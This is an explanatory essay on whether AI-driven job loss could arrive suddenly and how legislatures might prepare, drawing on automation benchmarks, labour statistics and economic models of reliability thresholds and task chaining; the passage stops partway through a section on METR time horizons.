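# Legislating for AI job loss that may arrive late and suddenly

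## The gap between AI capability and economic effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good deal of the paid work that people do at computers. Yet unemployment is low in the United States, where most of the proposed laws on AI job loss come from, and it fell over the past year. A legislator could conclude from these facts either that a wave of job loss is near or that nothing needs doing, but still has to vote on whether to spend money on a harm that may never arrive, or that may arrive faster than anyone can pass a law.

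### Freelance projects and the unemployment rate

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 past projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, animations, data analyses and small games. Each came with the brief, the files the freelancer had worked from and the finished product. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few ran past 100 hours or $10,000. The researchers gave the briefs and files to AI agents. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work, and whether it was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent had an "automation rate", the share of projects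 that pass, of 2.5%.

By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at 41.3%, about sixteen times the figure from thirteen months earlier, in 2025.

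Some of the rise comes from how the testers ran the agents. For the mid-2026 round, the Center used stronger supporting software, including a second agent that criticises the first one's drafts until it accepts them or the budget runs out. Such software is a less likely explanation for the jump since then, because the same Anthropic table has the model's immediate predecessor at only 17.9%. The 41.3% figure does not mean that AI could do 41.3% of jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, and most jobs involve more than self-contained commissions.

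The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the country's computer work, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

These figures make the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. The bureau generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so the rate excludes those who have given up looking. The labour force shrank by about a million over the year, and the share of adults who had a job or were looking for one fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed November's fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour market. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected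 a gain of around 90,000. But Rainey also quotes an economist, Carl Weinberg, who found the same report "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or near full employment. These totals don't show how much of this change, if any, is due to AI, because people also leave the labour force to retire, study or look after someone.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, has been growing too. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), and at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter alone (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). AI may have contributed to this growth, but the totals do not show how much. The economy still looks far more ordinary than a sixteenfold rise in the automation rate might lead one to expect.

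### Capability, reliability, diffusion and displacement

The difference between what an AI system can do and what a firm can safely leave to it explains part of the puzzle. **Capability**, which the Remote Labor Index measures, is what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. **Reliability** is how consistently a system does a task correctly when people use it repeatedly in real conditions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define reliability to include similar results from one run to the next, tolerance of small changes in the task, failures that users can predict, and staying within safety limits. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adopts their definition.

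Suppose an architecture office hands 100 jobs to an agent that does 41 of them well. If the office knew in advance which 41, it could stop paying people to do those. Usually it doesn't know, so someone skilled has to check all 100. In one of the Center for AI Safety's tests, a project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. A client who saw only the picture might well have paid for the work.

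Sorting the jobs by length would not help the office much either. The Center found that the models' success did not fall as projects took humans longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. Tawil points out that even a system that works 99% of the time may save little if a person still has to check everything it produces. Above some success rate, checking is no longer worth its cost, and how suddenly jobs could go depends a great deal on what that rate is.

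**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology through firms. A capable and reliable system can still change nothing at a company that has not connected it to its records, many of which sit in old, incompatible software. The company must also settle who is liable when the system makes an expensive mistake. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules restrict what the system may do.

Finally, **displacement** is the loss of a job, or of the work that made it up, because a machine now does that work. It can happen without unemployment. A translator who loses her clients to a machine and finds work in a school a week later has been displaced, but she may never be counted as unemployed. A law firm that stops hiring juniors displaces work without dismissing anyone. A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence against displacement than it first appears, although large and rapid displacement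 would be unlikely to stay out of the unemployment figures for long.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists had an account of slow diffusion well before current AI systems existed. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that one should expect this from a general purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, which spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. To use such a technology, a firm has to redesign processes, retrain people and patch software, and accountants record little of this as investment.

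The effect on the statistics follows from how economists calculate productivity. They take the growth of output and subtract the part that growth in capital and labour explains:

*productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)*

Suppose a firm of 50 people sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns five of them to rebuild its work around AI, and sales drop to $9 million. Capital and labour have not changed, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the five have produced a valuable new process that isn't counted as output. The next year they return to their usual jobs, the new process takes sales to $12 million, and measured productivity rises by a third. That figure is too high, because the process is an asset that isn't counted as an input. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity falls below zero and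 then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

The dip in measured productivity can be long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that electrification took a generation to pay off, while manufacturers redesigned their factory layouts. The unrecorded investments can also be large. In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they estimated that counting those that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 15.9% above the official level.

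The best evidence on AI itself comes from factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses on their technology in 2017 and 2021. Each standard deviation increase on their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity at first. A second method, meant to separate cause from correlation, estimated a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not think it is typical. They attribute the losses mainly to real disruption rather than faulty measurement. Half-finished stock piled up, and older plants abandoned management routines that had served them well. Early adopters that got through the early losses later grew faster, on average, than other firms.

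These data end in 2022 and mostly concern narrower tools than today's, such as software that inspects products for defects. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers large listed companies, finds no clear J-curve in technology firms' profit margins.

The J-curve is a theory of productivity, so it does not settle whether workers lose their jobs when the gains come. Under the theory, statistics that show little effect now are compatible with a large effect later, but they are just as compatible with a technology that disappoints, a possibility that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. In the factory study, adopters shed workers in the short term, while productivity was dipping, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use rising productivity as a warning signal. Over four years, though, heavier AI use went with slightly higher employment.

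### Three views of the AI jobs debate

People who accept all of this still disagree about what comes next. Tawil sorts them into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

People alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek and the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo take the prospect of mass displacement seriously, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office has warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years. The alarmed view is right only if AI can soon do most of the tasks in most office jobs, employers then adopt it quickly, and new jobs do not make up the loss. Its proponents can cite GDPval, OpenAI's test of common professional tasks, as evidence for the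 first condition. In March 2026, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at least as good as a human's 83% of the time.

That same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17%. The two tests used different models, but most of the difference is probably because GDPval sets defined tasks and the index sets entire projects. The patient, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, emphasised the lower score. They expect AI to spread over several decades, as electricity did, because systems lack important abilities, systems are unreliable, and organisations change slowly. The first reason is much weaker now that the best score on the index has risen to 41.3%. The other two do not depend on that score. Narayanan and Kapoor found that OpenAI's models of late 2025 were only modestly more reliable than those of a year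 and a half before, despite rapid gains in capability.

The excited think AI will create more work than it destroys. Some of them, such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, trust markets to do this unaided. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the J-curve papers, and David Autor think it is possible if firms and governments make the right choices. As with earlier technologies, when a service gets cheaper, people may buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either creates work. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%. But if one employee watching four self-checkout kiosks replaces four cashiers, and shoppers buy no more groceries, the shop needs fewer people.

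Tawil reduces the disagreement to two questions. The first is how fast AI will improve and how much obstacles will slow its adoption, and this is mainly where the alarmed and the patient disagree. The second, which mainly divides the alarmed from the excited, is how many new jobs AI will create and how quickly.

Tawil also observes that the views could come true one after another. The patient view might be right for years, while unreliable AI and slow-moving organisations hold adoption back, and then a breakthrough might remove these obstacles and suddenly prove the alarmed view right. This is the hardest case for a legislature, because every calm year would seem to confirm that waiting was wise.

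### From a bill to a payment

Waiting to legislate is risky because a legislature cannot help people through a new programme as soon as it sees them in trouble. In the US Congress, a bill normally goes first to a committee, and most bills get no further. Both chambers must pass the same text, most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president must sign the bill or Congress must override the veto. Congress also has to provide the money, sometimes in a separate law.

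After that, a federal agency has to write the rules. For a benefit aimed at AI job loss, it would have to decide who counts as displaced by AI, what proof a worker must provide and what happens when the employer disputes the claim. The agency usually publishes a draft and considers public comments before it finishes. If the payment runs through unemployment insurance, which the states administer, each state has to reprogram its systems and train its staff, and some may need to amend their laws. Workers can apply only after these steps are done, and they must then wait for a decision before they receive money. In an emergency, Congress can finish its part in weeks, but agencies and states find it harder to move quickly.

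The **legislative lag** is the time between the first visible harm and the day a law begins to help. Part of it passes before anyone drafts a bill, because lawmakers first have to notice the harm, and early statistics can be misleading or missing. In the report it published in December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs employers had added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. It has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey.

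A lag of a year or two does some damage if displacement is gradual, but lawmakers can learn from what happens and adjust. If displacement is sudden, most of the harm may occur during the lag. Before the harm shows, a legislature could create new protections and risk spending money on a problem that never comes, or it could wait for better evidence and accept the delay. It could also pass a **trigger law**, which takes effect only when a stated condition occurs, such as a rise in unemployment past a set level.

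## How steady progress can produce sudden job loss

A trigger law is worth the trouble mainly if job loss can come faster than a legislature can act. The argument that it can starts from the arithmetic of work with many steps, and does not require a sudden leap in the technology.

A paralegal who assembles a court filing has to find the right precedents, quote them accurately, number the exhibits and follow the court's formatting rules, and one bad mistake can sink the filing. If a job has *n* steps like these, and an AI system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets the whole job right is

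*P = pⁿ*

An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only 12% of 20-step jobs without an error. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) apply the same formula to a production line with 50 robot stations. If each station works 99% of the time, the line completes a full cycle without a failure 60.5% of the time. This rises to 95.1% at 99.9% per station, and to 99.5% at 99.99%. They argue that somewhere in this narrow range of station reliability, remote supervision can replace workers on site.

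The formula simplifies real work. Errors tend to cluster, since a system that misreads the brief will get several steps wrong at once, so for a given *p*, flawless jobs are more common than the formula implies. A system may also notice and repair its own mistakes. Either effect would lower the success rate per step that a firm needs, but unless errors nearly always cluster, the last few percentage points still matter far more than the earlier ones.

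### Two thresholds in a worked example

Suppose a firm pays a person 100 to do the 20-step job. An AI system can attempt it for 10. A person then checks the result for 20, always notices if something is wrong, and redoes a failed job from scratch for the usual 100. The expected cost is

*10 + 20 + 100 × (1 − P) = 130 − 100P*

This is less than 100 only when *P* is above 0.30, which requires a success rate per step of about 94.2%. Below that rate the firm has no reason to use AI for this job, so an improvement from 80% to 94% per step would not change what the firm does, even though it would look impressive in a test.

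The firm could also send out the AI's work unchecked. Suppose each failure that reaches a customer costs 1,000 in refunds, repairs and lost business. The expected cost is then 10 + 1,000 × (1 − *P*), which is lower than the expected cost with checking only when *P* is above about 0.978, or 99.89% per step. In general, checking saves money when the chance of failure, multiplied by the extra damage from an unnoticed failure, exceeds the cost of the check. Here the extra damage is 900 and the check costs 20, so the firm keeps its checker until fewer than about 2.2% of jobs fail.

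A **reliability threshold** is a success rate, like these, above which a firm saves money by handing work to AI, or by no longer checking the AI's work. The table shows the human labour in each job from one threshold to the other, as the failure rate per step repeatedly halves.

| Halvings since AI became worth using | Success per step | Jobs right first time | Human labour per job |
|---|---|---|---|
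| Before the first threshold | below 94.2% | below 30% | 100 |
| 0 | 94.2% | 30% | 90 |
| 1 | 97.1% | 55% | 65 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 75% | 45 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 86% | 34 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% | 27 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 96% | 24 |
| 5.7 | 99.89% | 98% | 22, then 0 |

Human labour falls from 100 to 90 when the firm adopts AI, declines gradually to about 22, and drops to zero when the firm dismisses the checker. The failure rate has to halve 5.7 times between adoption and dismissal. If it halves every year, workers and legislators have 5.7 years from the first visible effect until the work disappears. If it halves every quarter, they have 1.4 years, which is not much longer than it can take to pass a law and set up a benefit.

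Labour per job falls fastest at the start. The first halving removes about 25 units and the fifth removes fewer than four, so anyone projecting the trend forward shortly before the drop would conclude that the job was levelling off at around a fifth of its old labour.

But the example also weakens the case for sudden job loss. If the firm does the same number of jobs throughout, it sheds 78 of its original 100 units of labour before the final drop, most of them gradually. The drop can take away most of the employment only if the firm is doing many more jobs by then.

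### A translation firm

That is possible because cheaper work attracts more customers. In the essay *When will AI transform the economy*, the software engineer Infante imagines a firm that translates non-fiction books. A typical book has 5,000 sentences and takes a translator 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000. Reviewing a machine translation takes 100 hours, or $6,000, plus the time to redo any wrong sentences. If the firm publishes without a review, each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business, a figure Infante admits is arbitrary.

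Until the machine gets a little over 35% of sentences right, it only makes the translators slower. At 50%, a translator working with the machine costs about a fifth less than one working alone, and the savings grow steadily from there. On Infante's figures, publishing without any review becomes the cheapest option at roughly 97%, when the book would go out with about 130 wrong sentences. The firm would accept those errors because they cost it slightly less than a reviewer does. At that point, the translator's work on each book drops from more than 100 hours to none.

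While translators are still reviewing, their jobs depend on how many more books customers order as the price falls. If many authors would like a translation but can't quite afford one, the firm may translate so many more books that it needs at least as many translators as before. Infante compares this to the invention of the compiler, which made programmers far more productive and was followed by a huge increase in demand for them. Once the firm stops reviewing, more orders no longer protect translators' jobs, because the books don't require any of their time.

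The same can happen in the 20-step example. By the time the firm is ready to drop the check, the total cost of a job has fallen from 100 to about 32. If the firm passes the saving on to customers and they order four and a half times as many jobs, it still employs as many people as it did at the start. Dropping the check then eliminates all of their positions at once. The risk of sudden job loss is therefore greatest where demand has grown strongly, which is also where employment figures would have been most reassuring.

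Infante sees a similar pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo's cars could drive demonstration routes in 2010, but for about a decade and a half they needed a person on board. An error-prone system that needs an alert human beside it is only a driver's aid. Removing that person made a different business possible, a fleet that runs around the clock with little labour. Driverless fleets still needed some staff. One reader of the essay pointed out that workers at Cruise, another self-driving company, were each monitoring 15 to 20 cars remotely in 2023.

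### Why firms automate several tasks at once

In these examples the firm automates the whole job at once. It could instead automate the easy steps now and the hard ones later, which might shrink jobs gradually. Three economic models from 2026 give different reasons why firms might still automate in jumps.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from the idea that tasks affect one another's value. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used that disaster to describe production in which one bad component ruins everything, so the value of the output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. The economist Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a single worker, who divides a fixed number of hours among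 the tasks. The quality of each task rises in proportion to the time it gets. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest.

Suppose a job has four tasks, each with a quality of 1, and the output is worth $100. A machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The worker has a third more time for each of the other three, so the output is worth (4/3)³ × $100, or $237. If machines take over two tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the remaining two, and the output is worth $400.

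Now suppose the machine costs $145 per task. Automating one task adds $137, which is less than the cost, but automating two adds $300 and costs $290. A firm that considers the tasks together would therefore automate both, even though neither is worth automating alone. If the machine starts out poor and gradually improves, the firm automates nothing until the machine is nearly 99% as good as the worker originally was, and then automates two tasks at once. These gains are unrealistically large, because few people produce work twice as good when they have twice as long, but firms can automate several tasks at once whenever automating one raises the return to automating the next.

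In this model the worker who remains is more valuable than before, so pay can rise while machines take over part of the job, depending on which part they take. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay falls when automation removes the tasks that required the most expertise, because more people can then do what is left. As the Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains, an occupation that becomes easier to enter may gain workers while its wages fall, and one that comes to require more expertise may lose workers while its wages rise. Neither pay nor employment alone is therefore a reliable guide to how close a job is to disappearing.

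Imas adds that firms gain the most from automating a job's last remaining task. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm spends the money and still needs the worker. If this is the only task left, the firm saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. But a reader of the essay warned that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly weren't. Firms may put little effort into automating a job like consulting until other companies' tools can already do most of its tasks, and then automate the rest very quickly.

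#### One check for a chain of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that steady progress in AI can produce sudden changes because checking its work takes time. They model production as a sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand or check the result after AI does it. The firm can also let AI do several steps in a row, in a "chain", and have a person check only the final result. For example, a data scientist might ask AI to run an analysis and write the report on it. Checking the report takes about as long as it would if a person had run the analysis, but AI is more likely to make a mistake somewhere when it does both steps.

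If a chain fails, the worker starts it again, so the expected human time is

*time to check the final step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)*

where each *q* is the AI's chance of getting one step right. The check is a fixed cost of the chain. Adding another step costs nothing except a lower chance of success, and when AI is reliable that cost is small.

Demirer and colleagues model a job with one hard step and one easy one. A person takes 6 units of time to do the hard step and 8 to do the easy one. Checking AI's output at the end of the job takes 4. AI quality is a number α between 0 and 1, and AI's chance of success is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one. While α is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 14 units. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person does the hard one, and above that range AI does both.

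As α rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the time for the job falls from 14 to a little over 10. It then falls to 4 as α rises from 0.92 to 1. When the firm starts to chain the steps, the benefit of a small further improvement in AI jumps almost thirtyfold.

At that threshold, total human time starts to fall much faster but does not drop suddenly, so the change is gentler than in the 20-step example. The type of work, however, changes at once. Just below the threshold, a person spends 6 units doing the hard step by hand and a little over 4 checking the easy one. Just above it, a person spends all 10 or so units checking. If the two kinds of work need different people, the person who did the hard step suddenly loses that work, even though the firm's total hours have not changed.

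Chaining can also take work from people who are better at it than AI. In another of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step faster. But if AI does the steps on either side well, stopping for a human in the middle takes longer than retrying the whole chain. Letting AI do all three steps takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whoever does it best. The order of the steps also matters. When Demirer and colleagues arrange the same four steps in two ways, the firm gives half of them to AI if the easy ones are side by side and none if they alternate with hard ones. Many studies measure a job's exposure to AI by counting the tasks AI can do, which would give both arrangements the same score.

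The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking a short one. This is doubtful for something like a legal argument, where a reviewer may have to retrace the reasoning. Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining would still be worthwhile if checking time grew with the chain, as long as the extra checking for each added step took less time than doing that step separately. They also compared data on the use of Anthropic's Claude with lists of the tasks in each occupation, and found that people give AI consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. This supports the idea of chains but doesn't show that any job has yet disappeared because of one.

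#### Learning from one task to do another

In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), Philip Trammell asks why employers hire people for whole jobs when they could pay for each task separately. One possible answer is that doing one task makes a person better at another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half fixing it. People find it harder to fix code they did not write. If AI writes the code and the programmer then takes twice as long to fix it, fixing takes the whole day and the AI saves no time.

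When AI can also fix the code, firms can automate the whole day's work. Automating the second half of the job therefore matters far more than automating the first. In Trammell's model, workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because the practice helps them with tasks that it can't. When tasks are linked in this way, automating the first few barely affects output, while automating the rest affects it strongly. The effect may be larger across jobs, if machines can learn from one another's experience and one machine can do more kinds of work than any person does.

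Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, takes this as a reason to expect AI to raise economic growth much more slowly than the power of AI models suggests. It adds that the phrase "and then all at once" still applies, and asks when. Neither Trammell's model nor the other two can be used to predict the timing, because they show how a firm might respond to better AI, but not how fast AI will improve or how many firms are near a threshold.

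### From one firm to the whole economy

Sudden changes in individual firms can add up to a smooth curve across a national economy. Demirer and colleagues show this in an extension of their model, where each firm needs manual work and checking in fixed proportions, but firms differ in how well they can use AI. As AI improves or checking gets cheaper, firms find it worthwhile to use AI a few at a time. Under some strong assumptions, including that all firms organise their work in the same way, the total follows one of the smooth equations that economists already use to study automation. They also point out that one cannot infer from the total how firms organise their work. National statistics could therefore show only gradual change while many firms were close to a threshold.

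The total changes more smoothly when the thresholds are further apart. In the 20-step example, the firm's threshold for dropping the check depends heavily on how much damage an unnoticed failure does. The next table varies only the damage figure.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success per step at which checking stops | Years from adoption, if failures halve yearly | Years from adoption, if failures halve quarterly |
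|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.9% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.89% | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 9.2 | 2.3 |

An economy with a mix of such jobs would lose those where mistakes cost little, perhaps writing product descriptions, years before those where mistakes are expensive, such as doing structural calculations. The losses in the table span almost seven years if failures halve yearly, but fall within 21 months if failures halve quarterly. Faster progress therefore makes the losses come sooner and closer together.

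Jobs differ in other ways that spread out the losses. In a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the economist Luis Garicano separated jobs made of clean tasks, whose results are easy to verify, from jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. In the first kind, AI crosses the threshold quickly and the price of the work collapses, unless demand, regulation or a preference for humans protects it. Radiologists have the second kind of job. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases, and their specialty is now among the best paid, with record hiring. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) formalise the difference, showing that AI improves the worker's performance and leaves the worker in place when a job is hard to split, but takes some of the tasks and narrows the job when splitting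 is easy.

Several things could push the thresholds back together. The most distinctive is that many firms rent the same few AI models. Factories had to reorganise one by one for electric motors, but a firm that already uses AI with a human checker has done most of its reorganising and can get a better model through its existing software. If thousands of firms use one model, a new release that raises success per step from 99.8% to 99.9% could put all of them past the threshold in the worked example on the same day. They would probably not all act that day, because each firm has to satisfy itself that the new model is that reliable, and when failures are rare this means watching it do a great many jobs. Insurers and regulators may want to watch for longer.

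Common standards could have a similar effect. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that smooth technological change usually alters the content of jobs gradually, except when the number of jobs in a process changes or when standard interfaces make it easy to pass work from one worker or machine to another. Every firm that adopts such an interface can split its jobs in the same places. Competition might also hurry firms along, since a cautious firm may keep its checkers only until a rival without any undercuts it. Tawil's review for the Carnegie Endowment reports a concern among the alarmed that companies built around AI from the start will accelerate displacement.

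A recession could also lead many firms to reorganise around AI at the same time. Reorganising disrupts production for a while, as the productivity J-curve implies, so managers have a reason to put it off when orders are strong. When orders fall, they have less output to lose and more pressure to cut costs. Firms that crossed a threshold at different times over several good years might then all reorganise within a few months.

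How quickly job losses follow one another matters more to a legislature than how many there are in total. Suppose AI will eliminate all the jobs in ten occupations that employ 100,000 people each, and it takes two years from the first losses to pass a law and start payments. If the occupations disappear one at a time, a year apart, about 200,000 people lose their jobs before payments start, and the other 800,000 can be paid from their first day out of work. If all ten disappear in the same year, all one million people lose their jobs before payments start.

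### The objection that people will fill the gaps

In a written discussion with fellow AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo gave a general argument against sharp thresholds in AI's impact. He said that at any point, humans will be filling in whatever AI cannot do. If AI can do 60 of the 100 tasks in an industry, people do the other 40, and when it can do 70, they do 30. The industry gets steadily more productive, and there is no particular day when machines take over from people.

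Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* presents the economist Benjamin Jones's view that automation never takes over everything, because it always creates bottlenecks that only humans can resolve. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found something similar among programmers. AI brought large gains in writing code, but those gains shrank by the time software reached users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to people, firms increase their use of AI relative to people by only about 2.5%. At that value, cheap AI is of little use without people to work alongside it.

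Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, presents a formula by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for how much the slow parts of an economy hold back the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at work that makes up a share *s* of costs, output would grow by a factor of

*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy. With *σ* at one half, infinitely productive programming would raise total output by only about 2%, because everything else would still take as long as before.

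The reply accepts all of this and asks what happens when a gap closes. Autor's slides answer it for the extreme case in which machines can do everything. While people still do some essential share α of the work, output in a simplified version of the model is

*Y = Q^(1−α) × L^α*

where *Q* is computing power and *L* is labour. An extra hour of work is then worth α*Y*/*L*. If more computing doubles output and the workforce stays the same, the hour is worth twice as much. People become more valuable as machines improve, because nothing gets finished without them. But if machines learn to do the last of the essential tasks, output becomes

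*Y = A × (Q + κL)*

where *A* is a constant and κ is the amount of computing that would replace an hour of work. An hour is now worth *A*κ, the cost of the computing it saves, and it stays there however rich the economy becomes. Autor calls the change a phase transition and puts it in terms of whether anyone would miss us if we did not turn up for work. Before the transition they would. Afterwards there would still be plenty of work, but it would not matter whether humans did it.

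Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that something like gap-filling was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on the size of the economy until it was powerful enough to bypass human workers entirely. On this view, AI causes little disruption only as long as people are needed to fill the gaps in what it can do.

Nobody has shown that machines will close every gap in the economy, let alone quickly. If Benjamin Jones is right, they never will, and Autor's transition will not happen. This objection seems to me a strong argument against a sudden collapse of all employment.

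The argument that bottlenecks will preserve human work is much weaker for particular occupations, because the people who fill the new gaps need not be the people who lost the old work. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay that answers a version of this argument, agrees that people working with AI often do better than AI alone today, but denies that this settles whether workers will be "fine". If AI takes over the drafting of court filings and the number of judges becomes the bottleneck, there is a shortage of judges but the paralegals are still out of work. A few thousand well-paid people might do the remaining work in a field that used to employ a hundred thousand. Output would rise smoothly, but most of the hundred thousand would need another job.

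## Evidence on whether the effects arrive suddenly

The threshold argument leaves open how quickly AI moves from one threshold to the next. If AI goes from nearly always failing at a kind of work to nearly always succeeding within a year or two, workers and legislators get little warning. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a crashing wave and contrast it with a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at almost everything each year. They tested which pattern fits text-based work, using a wider range of occupations than any earlier study they knew of.

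### Ratings of office tasks

Mertens and colleagues started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They kept the 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into self-contained assignments of about 150 words, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

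People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each assignment and estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as just good enough, an 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better than that. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only the tasks that involve text.

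The models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points, for example from 60% to about 53%. About half of the occupational groups showed no statistically clear decline. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as one would expect if AI improves gradually across many tasks at once.

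The best models improved quickly. In the second quarter of 2024, they produced acceptable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on more than 70%. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, by 2030 the best models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks at the lowest standard, and 78% to 91% if the work has to be better than an average worker's. Near-perfect success at that higher standard would take until about 2035.

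These results do not fit well with the formula for a job made of independent steps. If a job that takes ten times as long has ten times as many steps, the success rate should fall from 60% to 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). Mertens and colleagues suggest a model in which success falls steeply with length only when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another. If that model is right, most long office tasks are not long chains of dependent steps.

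The assignments may be another reason. The average computer or mathematical task in the study takes a person 20 hours, and a 700-word answer probably doesn't contain that much work. Mertens and colleagues reply that a word limit should hurt the models most on long tasks, which would make the decline steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. But a brief description of the work also leaves out most of the steps where a model could make mistakes.

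### Why METR's curves are steeper

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gets different results by having agents carry out technical tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes people, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon, and METR gets an 80% horizon from the same curve.

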